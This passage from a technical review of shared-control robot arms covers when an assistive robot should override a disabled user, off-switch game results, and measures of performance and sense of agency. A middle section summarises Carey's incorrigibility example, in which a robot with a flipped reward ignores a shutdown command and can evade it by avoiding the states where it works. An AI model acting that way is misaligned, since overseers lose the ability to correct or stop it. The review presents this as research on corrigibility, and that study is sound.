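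### Contact the user wants

Every task at the table ends in contact, so a filter that keeps the gripper 2 cm away from every object would prevent the user from picking up either cup. The simplest solution is to leave both cups off the list of obstacles. This works without knowing which cup the user wants, but the arm can then knock over either one. Protecting the blue cup while the user reaches for the red one would require estimating the user's goal, and a wrong estimate would block the user from the cup they wanted.

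Feeding is harder, because the fork has to touch the person the filter is meant to protect. With a 2 cm margin around the face, the food stops short of the mouth, and some users can't lean forward to reach it. The designer could set the margin to −1 cm, so that h is still 1 cm when the fork reaches the lips. At a rate of 2, the fork could then touch them at no more than 0.02 m/s. But limiting the fork's speed doesn't limit how hard it presses after contact. Guler and colleagues cite a filter for robotic surgery that limits contact force directly, which suits feeding better.

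Another option, shown in LatentSafe's block task, is to prohibit the harmful result instead of the contact. The arm could touch the jug, or even lift it to pour, as long as the jug didn't tip over by accident. The filter would need to learn to tell pouring from knocking the jug over, and the two can look the same on camera at first.

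## Deciding when to obey a user the robot thinks is wrong

A user who pushes the gripper towards the jug may have slipped or may want to pour. A filter with a fixed margin blocks the push whatever the reason, while a robot that obeys every input allows it. To tell the two cases apart, the robot has to weigh the harm of obeying a mistake against the harm of overriding a user who was right.

Let p be the probability that the user wants what the input would do. Obeying costs L_obey if the user did not want it, and overriding costs L_override if the user did. The robot should override when

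(1 − p)·L_obey > p·L_override

which means that it should obey when p is above L_obey / (L_obey + L_override).

| What the input would do | Loss from obeying a mistake | Loss from overriding a wanted input | Obey when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the jug | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Tilt a full cup | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Head for the wrong cup | 2 | 5 | 29% |

If the robot is 90% sure that the user wants to touch the jug, it should still block the push, because obeying has an expected loss of 10 points and blocking only 4.5. Nine in ten of those blocks will stop a push the user wanted. With the cups, the robot should let the user steer left even when it is 70% sure that the user wants the blue cup.

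The 5 points for overriding matter as much as the 100 for the jug. If the designer leaves out the points for overriding, the threshold becomes 100% and the robot overrides whenever it has any doubt.

### Slips that the user model rules out

The probability p has to include the evidence from the push itself, and the noisily rational user model can make that estimate wrong. In this model, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best action. If touching the jug is about 95 points worse than the best action and β is 1, the chance of an accidental push is around e⁻⁹⁵. After a single push, the robot would be almost certain that the user wants to pour, and it would obey.

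People take more care near a glass jug, but a user who has forgotten which mode the joystick is in will still push forward. The designer can allow for this by setting a minimum slip rate. Suppose the robot starts with a one-in-three belief that the user wants to pour. A user who wants to pour pushes forward 69% of the time, while a user who wants a cup does so by accident 5% of the time. One push raises the robot's belief that the user wants to pour to 87%, so the robot blocks it. A second push would raise it to 99%, but only if the two pushes were independent. A user in the wrong mode will push again for the same reason, so the second push should count for little unless the user has released the stick or changed mode in between.

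The robot can also stop and ask. If asking carries a penalty of 1 point and the user always answers correctly, the expected loss from asking is 1 point for any p. When p is 87%, the expected loss is about 13 points for obeying and about 4 for blocking. With these numbers, asking is the best choice whenever p is between 20% and 99%.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has a reason to leave a decision to a person. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility, the game takes place once, and waiting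 does not reduce that utility.

Their first theorem assumes a rational person, who allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting is then never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A corollary is that, for a robot certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational.

Suppose the action is to grip the jug, which is worth 5 points if the user wants to pour and −100 if not.

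| Belief that the user wants to pour | How often the user answers wrongly | Act at once | Wait for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Never | 1.85 | 4.85 |
| 97% | 10% | 1.85 | 4.07 |
| 97% | 40% | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| 100% | 10% | 5.00 | 4.50 |

If the robot is 97% confident, it should wait for the user's answer unless the user answers wrongly more than about 38% of the time. If it is 100% confident, any chance of a wrong answer is a reason not to ask.

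A second theorem gives the general trade-off for a person who makes mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U. A correction is a decision by the person against the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions depend closely on how good the action is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because only the car knows what to do.

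In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

#### Replies to the game

Later work changes the assumptions one at a time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that people's errors are noisily rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person sometimes errs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty is not always enough.

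It is a strong assumption that nothing is lost by waiting for a wheelchair user's answer, because the user may have to change mode to give it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results depend on this assumption. Its own model keeps the assumption and treats the person as rational, but lets the person and the robot each know something that the other doesn't.

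In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which earns 1 point on average. They can average 1.75 points if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So a helpful assistant sometimes shouldn't defer even to a perfectly rational person.

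Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the best robot policy defer less. At the table, the user knows whether they want to pour, but only the arm's camera may show that the jug is behind the red cup, so neither can decide well alone.

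### Why an inferring robot can beat an obedient one

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the person decides. Shared control usually reverses these roles, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses that case. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot chooses whether to follow the order. The two share a reward, which is a weighted sum of features, but only the person knows the weights. The robot learns about them from the person's orders, which may be mistaken. The proofs also assume that each step is independent of the one before, so the robot's actions don't affect its later choices.

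They define the autonomy advantage as the average extra reward the robot earns compared with following every order. The optimal robot picks the action that is best for the average weights under its current belief. Milli and colleagues prove three results about it and similar robots:

- The optimal robot's advantage is never negative at any step, and it is zero throughout only if the robot acts exactly as an obedient one would.
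- The optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational.
- Any inferring robot whose estimate converges on the true weights eventually earns the largest possible advantage, and by then it follows an order only when the order is the best action.

A robot that infers what the user wants can do better than one that obeys each push because it combines evidence from several pushes. The user in the earlier joystick example wants the red cup and pushes left 57% of the time, forward 35% and right 8%. A robot that obeys each push loses about a third of a point per push on average. An inferring robot becomes nearly certain after a few pushes that the user wants the red cup, and from then on it goes left every time and loses almost nothing. The advantage is eventually larger for users who make more mistakes, but the robot also takes longer to learn from them.

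The optimal robot can disobey even the first order because of its prior belief. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable, is more cautious about disobeying. If the size of the weights is capped, it follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action. No other inferring robot is more obedient to the first order.

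This robot also acts the same way if it misjudges how noisy the user is, because a different noise level only scales all the estimated weights by the same factor. The optimal robot's behavior can change, because the noise level determines how strongly it weighs new orders against its prior.

### How misspecification reverses the result

These proofs require the robot's set of possible rewards to include the right one. If it doesn't (misspecification), the advantage can become negative. Milli and colleagues call a negative advantage "rebellion regret".

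For example, a robot might consider only the two cups as possible goals. One step from the jug, pushing forward is worth −100 whichever cup the user wants, so no belief about the cups can make it the best action. If the user wants to pour, the robot will refuse every push, and its belief will only shift between the two cups, neither of which is the user's goal.

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among ten actions. The true reward had ten features. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still reached the maximum advantage. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. This advice is easier to follow for features than for goals, because a longer list of goals gives each input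 more possible explanations.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders and calculates, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. A robot using the maximum likelihood estimate should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. With a ten-order trial period, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. A wheelchair-mounted arm could run the same test during its first sessions with a new user, with only the safety filter active.

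In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) doubts that such tests are enough, because a robot that checks for some kinds of error remains exposed to others. His example is a game in which the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. In half of those cases the risky action is worth −50, and the robot takes it whatever the person says. This 5% chance of losing 50 points lowers the average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the robot can gain at best.

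Adding a shutdown command that the robot may choose to follow changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. Hard-coding the robot to obey the command raises the average to 0.9 points. Even then, the robot can evade the command if it finds a route that avoids the states where the command works.

Carey concludes that safety should depend on something like one small verified module rather than on the whole reward function being correct. For a robot arm, the obvious candidate is a stop button that cuts motion regardless of the robot's belief about what the user wants. The button would need to be usable by someone who cannot reach across to the arm.

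#### A correction the robot cannot hear

The user can fail to correct the robot even when the right goal is on the robot's list of possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape needs its next block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

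Suppose the person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. The robot assumes that a person building the second shape would have done the same half the time, so the odds of the first shape only double. If b is the robot's earlier belief in the first shape, the new belief is at most:

2b / (1 + b)

A belief of 0.30 rises to 0.46. For any b below one third, the updated belief stays below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would also lead to the wrong shape, so the person cannot prevent the mistake. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, since the formula already describes a perfectly rational one.

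This happens because this robot interprets each action as if the person were working alone. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative, the robot predicts how a simple goal-inferring robot would respond to each possible action, then how a person who anticipated that response would act. It uses this prediction to interpret the person's real action, and in the blocks task it can identify the goal in one step. A user at the table might exaggerate in the same way, swinging far to the left to show that they want the red cup.

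Users don't necessarily exaggerate on purpose. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism on this point but reply that, whether or not users intend to teach, the method makes the robot more responsive to their actions. The evidence so far comes from one simple block-building domain, and the proof covers only problems where a single action can identify the goal.

### Handing back control when no goal fits

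A robot can look for misspecification while it is helping. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, estimate how well each known goal explains the user's motion. Their system, CASA, treats β as something to estimate separately for each goal during the task:

β = t·k / (2 × excess cost)

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of directions the user controls. The excess cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest possible cost of finishing from there, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole task. A user who moves efficiently towards a goal has a low excess cost, so β is high for that goal.

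Suppose a user steers for 20 steps in three directions towards a drawer that isn't on the list.

| Goal | Excess cost | Belief, with β fixed at 1 | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | 50 | Over 99.9% | 0.6 |
| Blue cup | 60 | Under 0.1% | 0.5 |

The motion fits neither cup well, but the probabilities must add up to 100%, so the cup that fits slightly better gets nearly all of the belief. CASA blends the user's command with the robot's and sets the user's share to 1/β, capped at 1. The best β here is 0.6, so the user keeps full control. If the user had headed for the red cup with an excess cost of 10, β would be 3 and the robot would supply two-thirds of the command.

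When β is low for every goal, CASA prompts the user to demonstrate the task, trains a neural network to represent the task's cost, and adds the task to its list. SARI also returns control to the user on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't learn their costs.

Eleven people, mostly with technical backgrounds, tested CASA by driving a simulated JACO arm from a keyboard. They moved to a goal the robot knew, moved to one it didn't, and poured from a cup, a task also new to the robot. The study compared CASA with unaided control and with blending based on distance to the predicted goal.

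For the known goal, CASA needed significantly fewer key presses than unaided control (p < .0001) and did no worse than blending, within small margins. On the two new tasks, CASA before learning required less effort (p = .0005) and produced less error (p = .005) than blending, because people had to work against the blended assistance. CASA performed about as well as unaided control there, as intended when the robot doesn't know the goal.

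After five demonstrations per task, CASA significantly reduced effort compared with unaided control (p < .0001). Participants had practised each task by then, so some of the gain may have come from experience. On the new tasks, they rated every method except CASA poorly, and they rated CASA poorly too before it had learned.

The estimate can't distinguish an unlisted goal from poor control. Someone with a strong tremor has a high excess cost even for the right cup, so CASA would withdraw help from a person who needs it. The costs also need careful scaling, since multiplying them all by ten divides every β by ten. A designer could set the cutoff separately for each user, using recordings in which the goal is known, like the ones Jain used.

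Handing back control is also the wrong response to some harmful inputs. If the user pushes toward the jug because of a mode error, the motion doesn't match reaching for any cup, so β falls and the user gets full control just before the collision. The rule works for choosing between cups, where a mistake loses 2 points, but the robot still needs a filter or a confirmation step for the jug.

### Insisting for a while, then yielding

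Sometimes the robot knows which goal the user wants but has a reason to prefer another. Nikolaidis and colleagues illustrate this with a user who guides the arm into an unstable grasp and drops the object. A robot that could predict the fall might pull towards a better grasp, provided the user would accept the change.

The model gives each user an adaptability, which is the probability that the user will switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot pursue it. The robot estimates the user's adaptability and current goal together. If the user keeps pushing against the robot, its estimate of their adaptability falls and it gives way.

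In shared control, only the robot's commands move the arm, so a robot rewarded only for the task could go to its preferred goal and ignore the joystick. To make the robot yield, Nikolaidis and colleagues subtract up to 0.32 points for each step on which it and the user disagree. The better goal is worth 11 points and the other 10, so roughly three steps at the full penalty cancel the benefit of insisting. The robot would therefore soon give way over a cup, but it would keep resisting a push into the jug, because it would take over 300 such steps to outweigh a 100-point collision.

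In the experiment, participants cleared two bottles from a table instead of attempting difficult grasps. Each of the 51 participants said which bottle they wanted to clear first, and the researchers then set the robot to treat the other as better. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots: one that always went to its own choice, one that always followed the user, or one that adapted.

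With the adapting robot, 9 of 16 people went to the robot's bottle on the final trial, and 12 did so at least once. With the robot that followed the user, only 2 of 17 ever switched bottles. The adapting robot's average task reward was significantly higher than that of the robot that followed the user (p = .001) and significantly lower than that of the robot that ignored the user (p < .001). Trust in the adapting robot averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale, which was significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored the user (p = .010) and not significantly different from trust in the robot that followed the user.

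The trust comparison has a flaw. The researchers told participants in the following and adapting groups that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving this warning to the third group, whose robot ignored inputs the most. A warning could have made disobedience easier to accept.

The reward figures also depend on the researchers' decision that one bottle was better. If the left bottle is too heavy to lift, steering the user to the one on the right helps them. But if the user just prefers the red cup, the robot has no better goal to offer, and 9 out of 16 people giving up their first choice would be a poor result. This method suits cases where the robot has information that the user lacks, and a designer has to identify those cases in advance.

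### Keeping the user's options open

A robot can avoid being wrong about the goal by not estimating one. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train assistants to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much the user's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that a sequence of actions can carry about the state it leads to:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s), over the probabilities of the action sequences A

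S_T is the state after T steps. When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the user can reach. A gripper in open space that can reach eight positions has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the gripper is wedged between the jug and a wall and can reach only two, it has 1 bit. The assistant's reward is the ordinary task reward, which covers things like avoiding collisions, plus the user's empowerment multiplied by a weight.

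Du and colleagues first used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. These results are from 100 trials with the person boxed in at the centre.

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, short list containing it | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal, short list without it | 55% | 3.30 |
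| Infers the goal, every square on the list | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference was faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. Listing every square as a possible goal did not help, so adding more goals does not always fix misspecification.

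Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long for a machine that is learning with a person. In a Lunar Lander study, Du and colleagues estimated it by trying ten random sequences of actions from each state and measuring how widely the final positions varied. They added this estimate to the reward of an assistant based on the value-threshold method. Twenty people played 50 games with each version, without knowing how the two differed. The participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment score and 17% without it (p < .0001).

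Participants also said the empowerment version made parts of the task easier, rating it 6.4 out of 7 compared with 5.55 (p = .007 after correcting for multiple questions). Their ratings for having enough control were 4.7 and 3.6, but this difference was not significant after the correction. Some lost sideways control in exchange for a steadier spacecraft.

When empowerment had too much weight, the assistant kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented people from landing. A robot arm could have the same problem, because closing the fingers around the red cup rules out many other positions. The designer would have to reduce empowerment's weight as the gripper nears an object. Empowerment also includes bad outcomes among the user's options. A position from which the user can knock over the jug may score higher than one from which they can't, so the collision penalty or a filter still has to protect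 the jug.

### Signs of a wrong estimate in use

Repeated opposing inputs are the clearest sign that the robot has misjudged the user. If the user wanted the blue cup, the model from the joystick example would predict a push to the left 8% of the time, and three in a row about once in 2,000 attempts. After three such pushes, the robot should doubt its estimate of the goal or its model of the user's errors. The error model could be at fault because a steady drift of the hand or a joystick in the wrong mode can also produce repeated pushes.

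The expected-loss rule determines how soon the robot should give way. Suppose the robot believes with 98% probability that the user wants the blue cup. One push to the left raises the probability of the red cup from 2% to about 13%, which is still below the 29% threshold. A second push raises it to just over 50%, so the robot should stop correcting. If the user instead pushes twice at the jug, where the threshold is 95%, the robot has reason to stop the arm and ask.

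Growing force is another sign, but a model that uses only the direction of the input can't detect it. A user who gets no response from a gentle push may push harder on the arm or joystick. The robot has to judge the increase against that user's normal range, since some people can't push harder and others have spasms that produce sudden strong inputs. A user already holding a joystick at full deflection can show frustration only by holding it there longer.

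A robot can easily misread an abandoned attempt. The user may let go before reaching any goal, back the gripper away and start again, or switch the assistance off. A robot that treats a released joystick as consent will keep moving towards the wrong goal. If it also learns from its recordings, it should not treat the place where the user gave up as a new goal.

Smooth motion with few inputs doesn't prove the estimate was right. In Zurek and colleagues' pouring task, blended assistance produced smoother paths than the other methods, apparently because it forced people to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring.

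## Measuring performance and the user's sense of agency

An arm under shared control can move smoothly with few user inputs and still be moving toward the wrong goal. A fair test therefore also has to establish what the user was trying to do and how much control they felt over the arm.

Hagenow and colleagues found that many papers in their survey introduced task-specific measures, partly because the field lacks a shared benchmark. According to *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), most studies of physically assistive robots test only one level of autonomy. Such a study can't show whether less help would have worked just as well.

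### What to record

| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Share of attempts that reach the user's own goal within a time limit | A neat grasp of the wrong cup looks like a success |
| Time | Time per attempt, with failures reported alongside | Leaving out failures favours a method that fails on slow attempts |
| User effort | Time spent steering, number of inputs, mode switches | A user who has given up also gives few inputs |
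| Collisions | Number, duration and force, for the whole arm | An arm that barely moves has few collisions |
| Harmful inputs stopped | Share of harmful inputs that the robot changed in time | A robot that blocks everything scores 100% |
| Harmless inputs overridden | Share of harmless inputs that the robot changed | The evaluator has to know what the user wanted |
| Workload | Questionnaire after each control method | An average can hide a rise in frustration |
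| Sense of agency | Questionnaire, or estimates of short delays | Users may rate the result instead of their control over it |

The evaluator should set the time limit and define success before the study starts. In BarrierIK's user study, one version looked fastest only because the averages left out its failed attempts.

A clinical test can show whether an improvement is large enough to matter. In *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, 15 people with profound motor deficits took a modified version of the Action Research Arm Test, in which people grasp, lift and place objects for a score of up to 57. Their median score was 3 with their own arms, and their average was 17 when they operated a robot remotely. The improvement was significantly larger than 12 points, a conservative estimate of the smallest change that matters to patients. This comparison was between having a robot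 and not having one, so it doesn't show which control method is best.

### Counting right and wrong overrides

Suppose a user makes 1,000 separate inputs, 20 of which would hit the jug by accident.

| | Robot overrides | Robot obeys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless inputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The robot stops 95% of the harmful inputs and wrongly overrides only 5% of the harmless ones. But harmful inputs are rare, so 49 of its 68 overrides (72%) are mistakes. Using the jug example's losses of 100 points for obeying a slip and 5 for overriding a wanted input, this robot loses 345 points, while one that obeyed every input would lose 2,000. The robot is therefore well worth having. However, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that frequent overriding without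 a clear reason can increase frustration and erode trust.

The evaluator has to define what one input is and what an override is for these counts to be meaningful. If the software reads the joystick 50 times a second, a one-second push produces 50 commands, but the user has made only one decision. Blending changes nearly every command slightly, so the evaluator might count as overrides only changes of more than, for example, 30 degrees in direction or half the speed.

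The evaluator also needs a record of the user's aim, because the same push can be a slip when the user is fetching a cup and deliberate when they are pouring from a jug. The simplest method is to assign the aim for each attempt. Participants can also press a button when they change their minds, as they did in Jain and Argall's study, or review a recording afterwards. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had participants use recordings to label how they had felt at particular moments, and the same procedure would work for labelling which overrides were welcome.

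Whether an input was harmful depends on what would have happened without the override. For example, a user who was about to turn away from a jug would not have hit it. Researchers can estimate what would have happened by running the same task in simulation, or with a foam jug, while the software calculates its overrides without executing them.

### Workload

Hagenow and colleagues found the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) more often than any other questionnaire. It asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually on scales from 0 to 100 on which a higher score means a heavier load. Many studies report only the average of the six scores, which can hide large changes in the user's experience. For example, if assistance lowers physical demand from 70 to 40 but raises frustration from 20 to 50, the average stays the same.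 Researchers should therefore report all six scores.

Some researchers adapt the questionnaire. Liang and colleagues used 11-point scales for mental workload, physical fatigue, negative feelings and satisfaction, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the standard version.

*Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* identified measures that correlated with how difficult people found the task. Software can calculate these measures while a person steers, so, unlike a questionnaire, they could help a robot decide when to offer help during the task. An evaluator could also use them to find the hardest part of an attempt.

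### Judging control and feeling it

People can feel in control of an arm while moving it, and they can judge afterwards whether they controlled it. Questionnaires measure the later judgement. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) adapted four statements from a virtual-reality study in which two people shared control of an avatar's arm. Participants rated whether the robot arm moved as they wanted, whether they felt they were controlling it and causing the movement they saw, and whether it failed to move as they intended. The researchers reversed the scores for the last statement.

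In the comparator model, a leading explanation of the sense of agency, people predict the result of an action and compare the prediction with what happens. If the user pushes left and the gripper moves left, the movement feels like the user's own. If the gripper moves forward instead, that feeling weakens, provided the mismatch is large enough to notice.

Psychologists measure the sense of agency indirectly through intentional binding, people's tendency to underestimate the delay between an action and its result when they caused the result themselves. Suppose a user presses a button and the gripper closes 300 milliseconds later. The user might estimate the delay at 210 milliseconds. If the robot triggers the same movement and a light marks the start, the user might estimate 280 milliseconds. The 70-millisecond difference would suggest that the user felt more agency when pressing the button.

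Estimating the delay between an action and its result doesn't require people to put their sense of control into words, but it does need a distinct action and a distinct result. Closing the gripper has both, whereas steering with a joystick is continuous. Stopping to make the estimates would also interrupt the task. Collier and colleagues used only the questionnaire.

### Agency at five levels of assistance

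Collier and colleagues had 24 people use a three-axis joystick to guide a seven-jointed Kinova arm to a small can. The software blended the direction of the user's command with the direction straight to the can. It was given the goal, so it never guided the arm towards the wrong object. At every assistance level, even 1, the arm moved only while the user was steering, and the joystick set its speed.

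Each participant grasped the can ten times, in five pairs, without knowing the assistance levels. After each pair, participants said which attempt had more assistance, or that the two were equal. Most noticed a difference in level of 0.2 but not one of 0.1. The five second attempts used levels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in random order, and participants rated their sense of agency after each one.

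Users' ratings of their agency fell on all four statements as assistance rose. The differences between assistance levels 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1 were not significant, but every other pair of levels differed significantly on every statement. Most of the loss therefore came between 0.25 and 0.75. Users may feel little change in agency if a designer lowers assistance from 1 to 0.75 or raises it from 0 to 0.25.

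Attempts with a higher sense of agency also tended to have longer, less efficient gripper paths (correlation 0.52, p < .001). The linear relationship accounts for about a quarter of the variation in path length. The exact p-value is unreliable because the test treats the 120 ratings as independent, although each person gave five.

The assistance level affected both measures, so this correlation doesn't show that feeling in control makes people steer badly. The robot's command always pointed straight at the can, so more assistance was almost certain to shorten the path. On a task where the direct route was wrong, such as reaching round the jug, the same assistance could have lowered both agency and performance. Some attempts with high assistance had both nearly ideal paths and agency ratings above the neutral point.

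#### The disagreement angle

Collier and colleagues propose a measure that the robot could calculate during the task. It is the angle between the user's command, u, and the executed command, a:

θ = arctan2(‖a × u‖, a · u)

The cross product, a × u, grows as the directions diverge, and the dot product, a · u, grows as they align. Arctan2 converts these two products into an angle between 0° and 180°.

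In the earlier blending example, the user pushes left at 10 cm per second, and the robot's command is 6 cm per second left and 8 forward. At an assistance level of 0.5, the blend is 8 left and 4 forward. The cross product of the user's input and the blend has size 4 × 10 = 40, and their dot product is 8 × 10 = 80, so the angle between them is arctan2(40, 80), or about 27°. Rescaling the blend to match the user's speed doesn't change the angle.

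| Assistance level | Angle when the robot's direction differs | Angle when both point left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 13° | 0° |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0° |
| 0.75 | 41° | 0° |
| 1 | 53° | 0° |

In the right-hand column, the user can't detect any level of assistance from the direction of motion. If the comparator model is right, the sense of agency should depend on how far the arm departs from the user's intention, and the assistance level should matter only because it changes that distance.

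In the study, attempts with larger average angles tended to have lower agency ratings. But those attempts also tended to have more assistance, so the angle may have added little information beyond the assistance level. A better test would keep the assistance level fixed and check whether the angle still predicted agency. Collier and colleagues claim only that the angle could stand in for one component of agency, the immediate feeling of it.

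The angle also doesn't measure changes in speed. If a safety filter cuts a forward push from 0.20 to 0.04 m/s, the direction stays the same, so the angle is zero. If the filter blocks the push completely, both inputs to the formula are zero, and most software returns an angle of zero, as if the user and robot agreed perfectly. For a robot that overrides harmful inputs, an evaluator should therefore also record the size of the change relative to the command, ‖a − u‖/‖u‖, which is 0.8 for the slowed push and 1 for the blocked one.

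#### The dial

In the second part of the study, the same 24 people set the assistance level with a dial, which started at 0.5 every time and could be turned before or during each attempt. They grasped either a thin bottle, which was easy, or a golf ball on a tee, which needed more precision. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter.

The average level was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 attempts. In 20.3% it was around 1, and in 4.7% it was exactly 0. Participants did not adjust the dial during two-thirds of the attempts, and they changed it noticeably during only 15.6%.

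These figures are weak evidence that people prefer an even split, because the dial started at 0.5. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced participants, and suspect that using the dial while steering took too much concentration. Starting the dial at a random position would help separate preference from habit. The attempts near the two ends are more informative, because participants had to turn the dial to get there. About four times as many were near full assistance as at none, so a lower sense of agency didn't stop people from choosing help.

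### What disabled users preferred

Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities may experience agency differently, so the study's results may not apply to the people who need such arms. Studies with disabled users are smaller and mostly measure satisfaction or preference instead of agency.

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010), studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who practised picking up six everyday objects with a robotic arm once a week for three weeks. One group steered the gripper's position and orientation manually. The other clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm fetched it autonomously.

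The autonomous group was faster and needed fewer commands, but it was not more satisfied. On a scale from −3 to +3 for the effect of an assistive device on the user's life, it averaged 2.00, compared with 2.19 for the manual group. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation within the autonomous group (0.67), so the study is better evidence that autonomy did not raise satisfaction as expected than that users preferred manual control. Each person used only one method, so they could not compare the two.

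In the autonomous group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (r = −0.90), while in the manual group the link was weak (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate their own poor performance better than the robot's. The groups were so small that one or two people could have produced much of this pattern, but it suggests that evaluators should test assistance when it works badly as well as when it works well.

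In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), ten people with mobility impairments ate pieces of fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. When the robot had low autonomy, they chose how the fork would pick up the food, when it would approach and at what angle it would reach the mouth. In other trials, the robot made one of these decisions, sometimes making a deliberate error. Eight more people rated videos of the system.

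Neither group showed a significant preference between the levels of autonomy. On average, participants said they would accept errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. The six people with greater mobility limitations rated items about autonomy significantly higher than the other four did (p < .03). One of them wanted to give a single command, control the robot's speed, and leave everything else to the robot.

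Even the low-autonomy version planned and carried out every movement. One participant, who had access to a Kinova arm without autonomous features, estimated that feeding himself one piece of fruit with it would take 45 minutes. The study's trials averaged a minute and a half. The results are therefore about who makes the choices during a meal and don't show that people would rather steer every movement.

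Users who adjust their own assistance don't necessarily choose the setting that performs best. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, including four with spinal cord injuries, tune how strongly an assistive arm helped them. Collier and colleagues report that participants chose settings that weren't optimal on the performance measures, even after trying the optimal one.

Preferences can also change from day to day, which a single session can't capture. Participants in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (2024) liked the arm moving by itself but didn't want this all the time. One participant preferred manual control for the independence but would use the computer when ill or less able to move.

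### Assistance that preserves agency

More assistance doesn't always reduce the user's sense of agency. Participants in a study by Genua and colleagues felt about equally in control with two systems, although the robot had a much larger share of control in one of them. Collier and colleagues cite several experiments in which automation raised the sense of agency. In one, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), people credited themselves with improvements that the assistance produced, even though they knew they were being assisted.

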